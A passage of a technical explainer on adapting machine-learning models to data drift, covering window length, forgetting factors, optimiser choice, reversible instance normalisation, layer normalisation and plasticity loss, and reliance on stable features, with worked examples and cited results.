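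Since ν appears in the formula, the right window depends on the model as well as on the drift. A flexible model needs more examples, and under fast drift there may not be enough recent ones. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, tested this on artificial streams of 5,000 examples. They compared naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as unrelated to one another within each class, with two more flexible relatives, A1DE and A2DE, which let each input depend on one or two others. These are the error rates with the best of three window lengths (20, 50 and 500 examples):

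| Drift | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Slow | 2.9% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The simplest model performed best under fast drift and the most flexible one under slow drift. Under fast drift, naive Bayes did best with the shortest window, as expected, but the two flexible models did better with longer windows, contrary to the team's predictions. Zaidi and colleagues explain that no window let these models learn the changing relations, so accurate estimates of the few constant relations helped them most.

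### Picking a window without knowing the drift

The formulas above require δ or Δ, which operators rarely know. It is also hard to estimate, because P_T has supplied only a single example. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a window without estimating the drift:

1. Start with r = 1, the newest example alone.
2. Measure the distance between the last r examples and the last 2r.
3. Compare this distance with 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper bound on the statistical error of r examples and shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√r.
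4. If the distance is no greater than 4S(r), double r and return to step 2. If it is greater, stop and train on the last r examples.
5. Stop as well when the record holds fewer than 2r examples.

Doubling the window lowers the statistical error by a known amount. It raises the drift error by at most the distance between the average distributions of the two windows, which the algorithm can estimate because each window contains at least r examples. Doubling is safe if this distance is small, but if it is large, at least one of the last 2r distributions must differ from P_T by more than S(r), so a longer window could add a large drift error.

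The guarantee is that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, the error is at most a constant times

min over r of [ C/√r + the largest distance between P_T and any of the last r distributions ]

plus a term that is barely larger than the first. C is a constant that depends on the class of models. Apart from the constant factor, the algorithm does as well on this bound as someone who knew the drift and chose the best r. If nothing has drifted, it loses almost nothing compared with training on the whole record.

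In Webb and colleagues' terms, the drift term depends on the magnitude of the drift, not on its path length. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which the correct labels in two small regions keep flipping back and forth. The distribution moves by Δ at every step, but no past distribution is further than Δ from the current one. A method that assumes steady drift of Δ per step keeps its window short and can guarantee only an error of order Δ^(1/3). Mazzetto and Upfal's method can use the whole record and guarantees an error of order Δ. Ignoring constants, for Δ = 0.001 the guaranteed error is 0.001 instead of 0.1.

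The guarantee has three conditions. The examples must be independent, which excludes many time series, such as daily electricity demand. The statistical error must shrink at a known rate with known constants. The distance in step 2 must also be computable. For classifiers, one can compute it by flipping the labels of the newer r examples and training on all 2r. If some classifier fits this altered set well, it agrees with the older labels and contradicts the original newer ones, so the relation has changed. For many classes of models, finding the best-fitting classifier exactly takes too much computation. An approximation also works but weakens the guarantee.

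A bound of "at most a constant times" also allows slow reactions. If we apply the rule to the running average, we could set S(r) to one standard error, σ/√r, which is less than the algorithm requires. Even then, a jump of one σ would not on average stop the doubling until more than 64 new observations had arrived. A fixed window of 27 would have fully recovered by then.

*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) relaxes some of the conditions for estimating how often each item occurs, such as each product bought from an online shop. For this task, the 2023 algorithm needs a fixed list of products whose length is known in advance. The 2024 algorithm estimates the statistical error from the data, so the shop can add and drop products.

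*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to data with no true labels, only several unreliable labelling rules. For instance, a rule that tells birds from mammals by their wings becomes less accurate when bats become more common. The method chooses its window by checking for changes in how often the rules agree with each other. It assumes that each rule is right more often than chance and that the rules err independently.

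Huang and Wang compare models by their losses instead of measuring a distance between distributions. They fit one model to each of several windows. A longer window is acceptable if, on the recent data in every shorter window, its model does almost as well as the model fitted to that shorter window. The method uses the longest acceptable window. Each candidate window is twice as long as the one before, so the method needs only about log₂ n fits at step n.

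On the nurse staffing data, this method was compared with seven fixed windows of 1 to 208 weeks. Its costs were 64% lower than those of the worst window and 3% lower than those of the best, which nobody could have identified in advance. On daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria, the method roughly matched the best fixed window, which was 30 days. Its main benefit is therefore protection against choosing a bad window.

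The user must still decide how much worse counts as "almost as well." Huang and Wang set the constant that controls this to 10 for electricity and 5 for nurse staffing, and they leave automatic thresholds to future work.

### Forgetting factors and step size

A window gives its oldest example full weight and then drops it. Exponential forgetting reduces the weight gradually. For a running estimate m and a new observation y, the update is

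m ← λm + (1 − λ)y

where the forgetting factor λ is between 0 and 1. An observation that is i steps old has λ^i times the weight of the newest. These relative weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so a factor of 0.9 remembers roughly 10 examples and a factor of 0.99 roughly 100.

Under steady drift, a forgetting factor λ has the same noise and lag as a window of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) observations, so a λ of about 0.93 matches the window of 27. After a jump, which of the two adapts faster depends on the accuracy required. Exponential forgetting leaves a bias of Jλ^k, which shrinks fast at first and then slowly. The bias falls below half the jump after 10 observations, compared with 14 for the window, but takes 32 to fall below a tenth of the jump, compared with 25 for the window.

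When Zaidi and colleagues tested naive Bayes under fast drift, its error rate was 18.6% with exponential forgetting and 25.3% with a window. But their fastest forgetting factor gave a memory of only about 7 examples, while their shortest window held 20, so the shorter memory may explain the difference.

The update can also be written as m ← m + (1 − λ)(y − m), which moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, does much the same with a model's parameters. After each example or small batch, it moves them a little in the direction that reduces the loss on that data. The step size γ sets how far they move. A large step follows new data closely and forgets old data fast. (In networks with normalisation layers, the effective step also depends on the size of the weights.)

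Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, analyse how well SGD follows a moving target. They assume a smooth loss with a single lowest point, which shifts by up to Δ per step. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the expected squared distance between the parameters and the best current ones is at most a constant times

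σ²γ/μ + Δ²/(γ²μ²)

where σ² is the noise in the gradients and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. The first term is noise and the second is lag. The best step size is proportional to (Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3). Apart from μ, this is the formula for the best window turned upside down, as one would expect if a step of γ remembers about 1/γ examples.

### Momentum

Most practitioners add momentum to SGD. The optimiser then moves along a running sum of past gradients, in which each gradient counts β times as much as the one after it. Sahu and colleagues conclude that momentum makes tracking worse under drift, and that the effect grows as β approaches 1. In one simulation, they tracked a moving target in 100 dimensions. The first two columns of results below give the mean squared distance from the target after 5,000 steps, and they seem to support this conclusion.

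| Noise variance | Plain SGD, γ = 0.10 | Momentum 0.9, γ = 0.10 | Momentum 0.9, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 5.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 27.41 | 2.36 |
| 0.8 | 4.29 | 40.67 | 3.90 |

But a momentum of 0.9 adds up about ten gradients' worth of movement, so the effective step is about ten times as large. The last column corrects for this by using a γ one tenth the size, and momentum then does slightly better than plain SGD. Sahu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for small steps and a fixed target, momentum amounts to changing the step size. Their simulation suggests this is largely true for a slowly moving target too.

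They also prove a lower bound showing that any method with a fixed β must lag for a time after each change, and that the lag lasts longer the closer β is to 1. The proof covers only step sizes γ below a limit proportional to (1 − β)². Under that limit, even the effective step, γ/(1 − β), has to shrink as β approaches 1, which would by itself slow the method down.

### Adam under drift

Adam, the default optimiser for large neural networks, keeps a running average of recent gradients, with forgetting factor β₁, and another of their squares, with forgetting factor β₂. It divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε, which prevents oversized updates to parameters with large gradients. With the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the averages cover roughly the last 10 and 1,000 gradients.

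Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, derive an upper bound on Adam's squared distance from a moving target. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the bound has four parts:

- Drift contributes a term proportional to Δ²/α², where α is Adam's step size.
- Stale gradients contribute a term proportional to β₁², because the average includes directions that suited earlier targets.
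- Noise in the gradients contributes a term proportional to (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁).
- Fluctuations in the average of squares contribute a term proportional to 1 − β₂.

Raising β₁ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the noise term by 95% but lifts the stale-gradient term from zero to 81% of its maximum. As a result, Adam's bound can be lower than plain SGD's when noise dominates and higher when drift dominates. A larger β₂ makes the step scaling steadier in the long run but slower to adjust. A larger ε shrinks the last three terms, which fits other researchers' reports that it stabilises Adam when tasks change.

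The actual error may be far smaller than its upper bound, so a smaller upper bound for SGD than for Adam does not prove that SGD tracks better. Sahu and colleagues word their conclusion accordingly and leave a lower bound on Adam's error to future work. The stale-gradient term looks particularly pessimistic because it grows with the size of the whole region in which the parameters may lie and does not shrink even if the target stops moving. The theorem also requires a step size no larger than a multiple of ε², which is tiny at the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸.

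More direct evidence comes from simulations of four problems, including a linear regression and a small neural network. In each, SGD did better when the target moved fast and the noise was low, and Adam did better when the target moved slowly and the noise was high. All the targets moved in artificial random walks, so we don't yet know how often real data drift fast enough for SGD to do better.

### Running fast and slow learners side by side

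An operator can also run models trained on different amounts of recent data at the same time, to balance fast adaptation against eventual accuracy. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) does this with networks that learn to reconstruct normal data and flag whatever they reconstruct badly. After the data changed, a model trained on the latest 2,000 examples adapted more slowly than one trained on the latest 100 but ended up more accurate. The final system combines models with windows of between 1,000 and 3,000 examples.

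Bach and Maloof proposed a simple version with two learners in 2008, which *LUNAR* (2020) describes and builds on. A stable learner trains on all the data and makes the predictions, while a reactive learner trains only on the last W examples. If the reactive learner was right and the stable one wrong on more than a set share of those W examples, the reactive learner's model replaces the stable one. In *Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2017) also use the gap between a long-memory and a short-memory model to decide which one predicts and when to reset them. Many drift alarms that shorten a single model's window rely on a similar comparison.

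Suppose the 126-observation running average makes the estimates, and the 27-observation average takes over when the two differ by more than three standard errors, which is 0.51 when σ = 1. After a jump of one σ, the gap between the averages grows by 0.029 per observation and passes the threshold after about 18. The pair has the low noise of the long window in quiet periods and recovers from this jump almost as fast as the short window alone. After a jump of half a σ, however, the gap peaks at 0.39 and then closes. The pair will usually fail to detect this jump, and its estimates will take the full 126 observations to recover. A lower threshold would detect more small jumps but would also cause more false alarms, each of which discards useful data.

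A second learner also needs its own training and memory, and comparing the two requires true labels. If labels arrive three months late, any switch between them comes at least three months late.

With more than two windows, the operator does not have to guess which short window will be safe. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) tests this in simulations where a system repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards rise and fall in cycles of unknown length. If the window is much shorter than the cycle, the system can mistake a temporary low for a lasting change. The method runs four windows of 8 to 64 blocks of data at once and acts on the shortest one that has agreed with the longest for long enough. It switched to a better option 27% faster on average than the longest window alone and made no false switches. A fixed short window made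 one false switch in 30 runs. This is weak evidence that short windows are unsafe, although the error occurred in the run with the longest cycle, as one would expect.

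## Normalisation: what it protects against and how it can slow learning

Normalisation can sometimes make it unnecessary to retrain a model after a change in the data. If a shop expands and its electricity use doubles at every hour of the day, a forecaster that divides each hour's use by that week's average needs no new training, because the relative pattern stays the same.

In machine learning, "normalisation" refers to two different operations. Instance normalisation rescales each input window before it reaches the model. Layer normalisation rescales the signals that pass between the layers of a neural network. Either can hinder adaptation, instance normalisation because it discards information about the input, and layer normalisation because it can shrink the steps by which a network learns.

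### Reversible instance normalisation

Standard normalisation subtracts a single mean from every reading and divides the result by a single standard deviation, both calculated over the whole training set. Both stay fixed after deployment. If consumption later rises by half, the inputs fall outside the range of the training data.

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which Taesung Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022, calculates a new mean and standard deviation for every input window. For a window x of L readings:

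μ = (x₁ + … + x_L) / L

σ² = [(x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_L − μ)²] / (L − 1)

The model f receives the rescaled window, and a final step reverses the rescaling on its forecast:

x̃ = (x − μ) / σ

ŷ = σ f(x̃) + μ

Suppose every reading in the window doubles and then rises by 10. The rescaled window x̃ does not change, so neither does f(x̃), and the final step doubles the forecast and adds 10. A change of level or scale that continues into the future therefore does not reduce accuracy. The correction needs no labels and does not change the model's weights.

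It is complete only when the whole window comes from after the change. For example, if the window holds one week of hourly readings (168) and the level jumps from 100 to 200, then after 84 hours half the window is still old, so μ is 150 and σ is about 50. The latest readings are rescaled to +1. A model that has learned to continue from the latest readings outputs +1 and correctly forecasts 200, while one that has learned to return to the window's average outputs 0 and forecasts 150. Accuracy in the first week after a jump therefore depends on what the model learned in training.

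### What rescaling removes

RevIN does not help when the level itself affects what happens next. Consider a tank with a capacity of 100 that fills by 2 units an hour, and two windows of five readings:

| | Last five readings | Next five readings |
|---|---|---|
| Low tank | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 | 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 |
| Nearly full tank | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |

Both windows have a standard deviation of 3.16, and both become −1.26, −0.63, 0, 0.63, 1.26 after rescaling, so the model has to give the same output for both. The final step then adds back 24 or 94. If the two situations are equally common, the output with the lowest squared error lies halfway between the two futures. The forecasts are 30, 31, 32, 33, 34 for the low tank and 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 for the nearly full one. Both are wrong by up to 4 units, and more training data will not improve them. A model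 that received the actual levels could learn to forecast both tanks exactly. Berthelier and colleagues make the same argument with a signal that stops rising at a fixed ceiling.

Normalisation can also change the kind of shift a model faces. Suppose 90% of training windows come from low tanks, and the operator then starts keeping the tank nearly full 90% of the time. The relation between the actual level and the future has not changed, so this is covariate shift, and a correct model of the actual levels stays correct. After rescaling, however, the same input leads to a flat future far more often than before, which is concept drift. For a nearly full tank, the best fifth forecast is 107.2 under the old mix and 100.8 under the new one, so the normalised model has to be retrained to reduce its average error. This is the reverse of the census example, in which adding a variable for English ability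 turned apparent concept drift into covariate shift.

Suppose the operator installs an overflow pipe that stops the water at 60. A window of 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 used to precede a steady rise and now precedes a flat line at 60. RevIN calculates the same mean and standard deviation for this window, so the forecast does not change. A model that uses actual levels makes the same mistake while it is frozen, but it can learn the new limit when trained on new examples. The normalised model cannot learn any limit because its input does not contain the level.

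### Electricity and traffic

How much these effects matter depends on the data. Berthelier and colleagues tested PatchTST, a transformer that processes a series in short segments, on records of electricity use, solar power and road traffic. They changed only the normalisation, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. To separate changes over time from differences between customers or sensors, they excluded later dates and a group of customers or sensors from training. The table gives the mean squared error of 24-step forecasts from 168 readings, averaged over five runs, with all tests on later dates.

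| | New users: standard | New users: RevIN | Known users: standard | Known users: RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23.55 | 0.93 | 20.56 | 8.52 |
| Solar | 2.35 | 1.31 | 2.30 | 1.47 |
| Traffic | 6.51 | 7.30 | 6.96 | 8.10 |

On the Electricity dataset, RevIN cut the error by a factor of 25 for new customers but only 2.4 for known customers. The larger reduction therefore reflects transfer to customers of a different size more than drift over time. The gain also depends on the model. For known customers, RevIN reduced the error of a simple linear forecaster using 504 past readings only from 18.55 to 17.00.

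Berthelier and colleagues also removed parts of RevIN one at a time. Removing the learnable stretch and offset, which the original method applies after the rescaling, made almost no difference. Calculating the training loss before the reversal step cut the error for new electricity customers from 0.93 to 0.59. They suggest that this gives small and large customers equal weight in training.

On Traffic, RevIN raised the error by 12% for new sensors and 16% for known ones. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that traffic changed little over time and that RevIN pushed the training and test inputs further apart. By their measure, the distance between the training and test periods was 0.32 in the raw data and 0.92 after instance normalisation. But standard normalisation, which only changes the units, raised the distance to 1.39, so these numbers are a poor guide. It seems more likely that RevIN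 raised the error by removing useful information about the level and scale of traffic, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

In *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models*, Yu, Jiang and Yang (2026) found a different pattern on datasets with the same names. They trained small networks to forecast from 96 past readings and averaged the error over four forecast lengths. RevIN cut the error on Traffic from 0.520 to 0.474 and left it almost unchanged on Electricity, at 0.194 compared with 0.193. They had already standardised the data, so these errors are not comparable with those in the table. The model, window length and test users also differ, and Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once. An operator cannot infer from the type of data alone whether RevIN will help.

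### Over-stationarisation and partial normalisation

A time series is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time. *Over-stationarisation* is the loss of useful information from making a series look more stationary than it is. The term comes from work on the Non-stationary Transformer, a 2022 design that rescales the input but passes the removed mean and standard deviation to the network's attention layers. This approach only works for networks with attention layers. Other methods learn to predict the future mean and spread instead of reusing past values, but Berthelier and colleagues note that these methods are more complicated to train.

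Yu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy that removes only part of the level and scale:

x̃ = (x − αμ) / σ^α

ŷ = σ^α f(x̃) + αμ

With α = 1 this is RevIN, and with α = 0 it leaves the window unchanged. In the tank example, α = 0.95 gives the low window a rescaled mean of 0.40 and the nearly full one a mean of 1.57, so the model can tell them apart. But 5% of any future change in level also reaches the model, so it has less protection than with RevIN.

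The table shows their squared error on four datasets. ETTh2 and ETTm2 hold readings from electricity transformers.

| | No instance normalisation | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 | RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.298 | 0.246 | 0.315 | 0.355 |
| Solar | 0.227 | 0.223 | 0.229 | 0.256 |
| ETTh2 | 0.480 | 0.423 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| ETTm2 | 0.308 | 0.357 | 0.285 | 0.286 |

On exchange rates, full RevIN did worse than no instance normalisation, and keeping 5% of the level and scale did better than either. But on ETTm2, keeping 5% was the worst of the four choices. Yu and colleagues used α = 0.99 in their main experiments, and on exchange rates that setting did worse than no instance normalisation. An operator could choose α on held-out data, but those data come from before deployment and may be a poor guide to later shifts.

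### Means, medians and a failed adaptive rule

RevIN's mean and standard deviation are sensitive to extreme readings. In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) tested a version that uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a reading from the median.

Choosing between the mean and the median involves a small version of the trade-off between robustness and fast adaptation. In a window of 336 readings, one stray value 1,000 units too high moves the mean by about 3 units and barely affects the median. After a lasting jump in level, the mean starts to move with the first new reading, while the median stays near the old level until about half the window (168 readings) is new. Fu and Yang describe this dilemma as noise against signal.

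In tests with a linear forecaster on the Electricity dataset, RevIN raised the squared error of 96-step forecasts to 104.0, from 13.3 without instance normalisation. The mean absolute error only doubled, which suggests that a few very large errors caused most of the rise in squared error. A version of RevIN that uses medians had a squared error of 12.9.

This seems to contradict the large gain on Electricity in Berthelier and colleagues' study. Fu and Yang blame extreme outliers, but their diagnostics suggest another possible cause. On Electricity, the ratio of standard deviation to MAD averaged more than 500 million. A ratio that large arises when at least half the readings in a window are identical, making the MAD practically zero. Berthelier and colleagues found long stretches of zeros in some of their data where values were missing, and removed windows with constant readings before training.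 That could explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

Fu and Yang also designed an adaptive method, which came last of the five they compared. Its average rank was 4.17, against 2.08 for the plain median method, where 1 is best. The adaptive method measures how often a dataset's windows contain a sudden change in their last quarter. If at least half the windows do, it uses RevIN, because they expected the mean to respond faster to a new regime. Otherwise it uses a variant of the median method.

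The rule chose RevIN for Electricity and so failed as RevIN did. When Fu and Yang reversed the rule on a sample of the Electricity data, it had the lowest error of the methods they compared there. They take this as a sign that a better rule could work. But the reversed rule used the median variant throughout, so the result doesn't show whether switching helps. The results are also noisy: RevIN run on its own had an error of 104, while two runs of the adaptive method, which should have been identical to it, had errors of 128 and 195.

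The method is also adaptive only in that it makes one choice per dataset before training. It never revises that choice in use, so its poor result is not evidence against changing the normalisation as new data arrive.

### Other adaptive versions

RevIN adds back the same mean at every future step, although a past mean usually becomes less accurate further ahead. *FreqLite* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) adds a learned correction for each step. Part of it extends the recent drift, defined as the mean of the window's second half minus that of its first half. A learned gate between 0 and 1 controls the strength of the correction.

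On national illness records, which change strongly over time, the correction cut the squared error of an otherwise identical linear model by 0.4% to 0.7%. The complete FreqLite system cut it by 3.2% to 4.8%, but most of that gain came from other parts of the system, since it remained when the gate was almost closed. On artificial series, the correction raised the error by 0.3% when there was no drift and lowered it by 1.4% when drift was strongest.

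These small effects make sense. In units of σ, the recent drift is a weighted sum of the rescaled readings, so a linear model can already learn to extend it. The correction also doesn't restore the missing level, because the two tanks have the same rescaled window and the same recent drift, and so receive the same correction.

*NoRIN* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) replaces the straight-line rescaling with a curve that compresses extreme readings. When Zhang and Xiao trained the curve's shape together with the model, it returned to almost a straight line within a few passes through the data. So they chose the shape by a separate search on validation data, and they report that this version beat RevIN across 90 combinations of model, dataset and forecast length. NoRIN still subtracts a typical value from each window and divides by a typical spread, so the two tanks remain indistinguishable.

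### Normalisation layers and the effective learning rate

Layer normalisation affects how a network learns. Each unit in a network calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean of all the sums in the layer and divides by their standard deviation. (Batch normalisation instead takes these statistics across many examples, and operators can recalculate them in use to update a model without labels.)

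If all the weights θ that feed such a layer triple, the sums triple too, and the normalisation cancels the change. The network gives the same predictions and has the same loss ℓ. For any positive number c:

ℓ(cθ) = ℓ(θ)

The size of the weights still affects learning:

1. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives c∇ℓ(cθ) = ∇ℓ(θ), so weights that are three times as large have a gradient one third as large.
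2. Gradient descent moves the weights by η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate, so the step is also one third as long.
3. Only the direction of θ affects the predictions. A step one third as long, applied to weights three times as long, turns that direction by only about a ninth as much.

The *effective learning rate* is therefore η/‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the norm, or length, of the weights. Adam rescales the gradients, which roughly cancels their shrinkage as the norm grows, so its effective learning rate is about η/‖θ‖. Tripling the norm cuts the rate to a ninth under gradient descent and to a third under Adam.

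Weights tend to grow during training. Multiplying them by a constant does not change the loss, so each gradient step is at right angles to the weights and, by Pythagoras' theorem, always increases their norm. If the norm starts at 1 and every step has a length of 0.01, the norm reaches 3 after 80,000 steps and about 10 after a million.

Smaller steps mean a longer memory, so growing weights act like a lengthening data window and slow the network's adaptation after a change, even though η stays the same. Weight decay limits this effect by shrinking all weights slightly at each step.

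### Five hundred rounds of relabelling

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can no longer reduce its training loss as effectively as a newly initialised network. The definition concerns how well a network fits its training data, not how well it predicts new cases.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, induced this loss in a small image network. They assigned random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, and trained the network to memorise them. They then drew new random labels for the same photographs, an extreme case of concept drift, and continued training, repeating this process 500 times.

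The weights grew whether or not the network had normalisation layers, and performance on later rounds fell in both cases. The gradients grew until training became unstable in the network without the layers, but shrank in the network with them, as the derivation predicts. Rescaling the normalised network's weights to their original norm after every round did not change its predictions at that moment, but kept it learning about as well as a new network, even after hundreds of rounds. The growth of the weights therefore caused the slowdown in this experiment.

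Normalize-and-Project puts a normalisation layer before every nonlinear function and regularly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm, so the effective learning rate follows whatever schedule the operator sets. The method barely changed accuracy on ordinary image tasks without drift. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its true labels was 94.64%, compared with 94.65% for the usual network, and accuracy on the larger ImageNet was 77.26%, compared with 77.08%.

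They also tested Rainbow, a program that learns Atari games from its score, on ten games in sequence and then on the same ten again. On the second pass, agents with Normalize-and-Project learned about as well as new networks, while the standard agent learned poorly, with or without layer normalisation. The test made adaptation easier than it usually is in deployment, because the team reset the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule at each change of game, and an operator often does not know when a change has happened.

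When agents trained on a single game, keeping the effective learning rate constant by fixing the weight norm often led to worse scores than letting the weights grow. Some agents made no progress. Their scores recovered when the team gradually lowered the learning rate from 0.0000625 to 0.000001. Agents evidently needed smaller steps to master parts of these games, so the slowdown caused by growing weights can help while the task stays the same, even though it hurts the network after a change.

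In a follow-up, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) therefore raise the learning rate only temporarily. They keep the weight norm fixed and return the rate to a high value on a regular cycle or when an alarm detects a rise in the loss. The high rate helps the network replace features it learned from early data, and the rate then falls so that the network can make fine adjustments. They report better accuracy on new cases for image classifiers whose training set grows over time and for agents that learn from rewards. With an alarm, the method depends on detecting the change soon enough, and a false alarm would disturb a model that was working well.

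### How layer normalisation preserves plasticity

There is also good evidence that layer normalisation helps networks keep learning. Inactive units are a common cause of lost plasticity. A ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, outputs zero for any negative sum. If a unit's sum becomes negative for every input, small changes to its weights no longer affect its output, so its gradient is zero and its weights may never change again. Lyle and colleagues found that inactive units build up soon after a sudden change in the labels.

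Layer normalisation can revive such units because it makes each unit's output depend on the other units' sums. For example, a layer might have two sums, 3 and −4, and a simplified normalisation that divides each by their joint length, 5. The normalised values are 0.6 and −0.8, and the ReLU sets the second to zero. If the second sum changes from −4 to −3, the joint length falls to 4.24 and the first value rises from 0.6 to 0.71. The inactive unit still outputs zero, but its weights affect the network's predictions through the other unit, so they receive a gradient.

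Lyle and colleagues prove that this gradient is nonzero as long as another unit in the layer is active and neither sum is exactly zero. It is much smaller than usual, but Adam rescales small gradients and can still move the weights far enough to reactivate the unit. The normalisation has to come before the ReLU, because otherwise the inactive unit's gradient stays at zero.

Layer normalisation keeps each unit's summed input in a useful range as the data change. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss* concludes that plasticity loss has several independent causes, and that combining layer normalisation with weight decay prevents most of it in a range of artificial tasks. The two work well together because layer normalisation keeps units active, while weight decay limits the weight growth that would shrink the effective learning rate.

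Ordinary drift may be less damaging than the 500 complete relabellings in the same study. Lyle and colleagues also varied the share of labels that changed at once, changing smaller shares more often so that the total number of changed labels stayed the same. Changing 1% at a time barely affected the networks' ability to learn, while changing 10% at a time made it decline much faster. A model whose data change slowly may therefore lose little plasticity this way.

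Large target values can also damage plasticity. Networks that first learned to predict numbers far from zero were later slower to learn new targets, and layer normalisation reduced this problem but did not remove it. RevIN might help if the training loss is calculated before the reversal step, since the targets then usually stay closer to zero, but none of these studies tested the combination.

### Lost information and slow learning

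Strictly speaking, normalisation slows adaptation only when it is applied through normalisation layers and the weights can grow unchecked. The network can still represent the new relation but needs more training steps to learn it. The strongest evidence comes from artificial tasks with abrupt changes, where holding the weight norm constant largely solved the problem.

For RevIN, the evidence supports a different claim, that it can limit a model's accuracy however much the model is retrained. None of the RevIN experiments measured adaptation speed, because they all trained a model once and then froze it. As in the tank example, RevIN can create a need to adapt by turning covariate shift into concept drift. But when only the level or scale changes, a model with RevIN needs no new examples.

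Lost information and slow learning need different remedies. If normalisation has removed the water level from a forecaster's input, the level has to be added back, because raising the learning rate won't recover it. A higher learning rate can help when the network's steps have become too small. An operator with plenty of data from after the change can tell which problem a model has by training two new models on that data, one with the same input normalisation and one without. If the new model with the same normalisation clearly beats the old one after its updates, the old network is learning too slowly. If it does no better but the model without input normalisation does, the rescaling has removed something useful.

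## Relying only on stable features, or planning for the worst case

RevIN discards the level and scale of each window because its designers expected both to change. A predictor can similarly be trained to ignore any feature whose relation to the label might change, and to rely on others that are less informative but more stable. It then needs no update when that relation changes, but it makes more mistakes while the relation holds.

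### The break-even point

Suppose a predictor can use either of two features. The stable one gives 75% accuracy in every period. The changeable one gives 90% until its relationship to the label reverses, then 10% until the predictor relearns it, and then 90% again. These numbers match a simulation in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023). Colored MNIST, a common image test, has the same structure. A handwritten digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and its colour predicts the label better until the colours swap.

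Combining the two features does not raise accuracy above 90% if their errors are independent. Whenever they disagree, the 90% feature is more likely to be right, so the best rule always follows it.

Let T be the time between reversals and L the time from a reversal until the predictor has relearned the feature. The changeable feature's average accuracy is

90% − 80% × L/T

Average accuracy exceeds 75% when the relearning time L is less than 15/80, or 18.75%, of the time T between reversals. If the meaning reverses once a year, the predictor has 68 days to relearn it. This assumes that accuracy stays at 10% until relearning is complete. If accuracy climbs steadily from 10% to 90%, the accuracy lost during relearning halves and the limit rises to 37.5%.

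Relearning can be quick because the predictor only has to learn whether the feature now agrees or disagrees with the label, and a majority among nine new labelled cases gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. Waiting for those labels can take much longer. A lender whose labels arrive after 90 days cannot start relearning until then, so reversals must be more than 480 days apart for the changeable feature to be worth using, however fast the learner is. The table shows the changeable feature's average accuracy when relearning takes 10 days once labels start to arrive.

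| Time between reversals | No label delay | 90-day label delay |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 83.3% | 23.3% |
| 1 year | 87.8% | 68.1% |
| 2 years | 88.9% | 79.0% |

Even if labels arrive without delay, the stable feature predicts better when reversals come more often than every 53 days. If the delay equals the time between reversals, each label reflects the previous meaning, and a predictor that relies on these labels will be wrong about 90% of the time for most of each period.

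The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are spread over time. A hospital might prefer a model with a steady 75% accuracy to one that is usually better but fails almost completely for two months.

In practice, many features weaken without reversing. The changeable feature here could fall from 90% to 76% and still beat the stable one without relearning.

### Aligning features across periods

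Designers often do not know which features are stable, so several training methods are meant to find them by comparing past periods. In most of these methods, the predictor consists of φ, which turns an input into features, and f, which turns features into a prediction. R_e is the risk in period e.

Feature alignment looks for features that have the same distribution in every period:

minimise Σ R_e(f∘φ) + λ × D

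D is the distance between the distributions of φ(X) in different periods, and λ sets its weight. One version trains a second network to predict the period from the features, and trains φ to make that prediction inaccurate. Measuring D requires no labels, so the method can use recent inputs whose labels have not arrived.

Alignment assumes that a given feature value means the same in every period and that the labels keep the same frequencies. Label shift breaks the second assumption. In the earlier screening example, a perfect test for the disease would flag 20% of patients at the clinic and 2% of the wider population, and alignment penalises this difference. A predictor that has to flag the same share q in both places errs on at least |20% − q| of cases at the clinic and |q − 2%| in the wider population, so its average error rate across the two is at least 9%. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy,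 Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that removing information about the environment can also remove information about the label.

Aligning the features separately within each class avoids this problem but requires labels from every period. Plain alignment also fails under pure concept drift, such as the property reader's change of interests, because the features are still aligned after their meaning reverses.

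### Seeking a constant relation to the label

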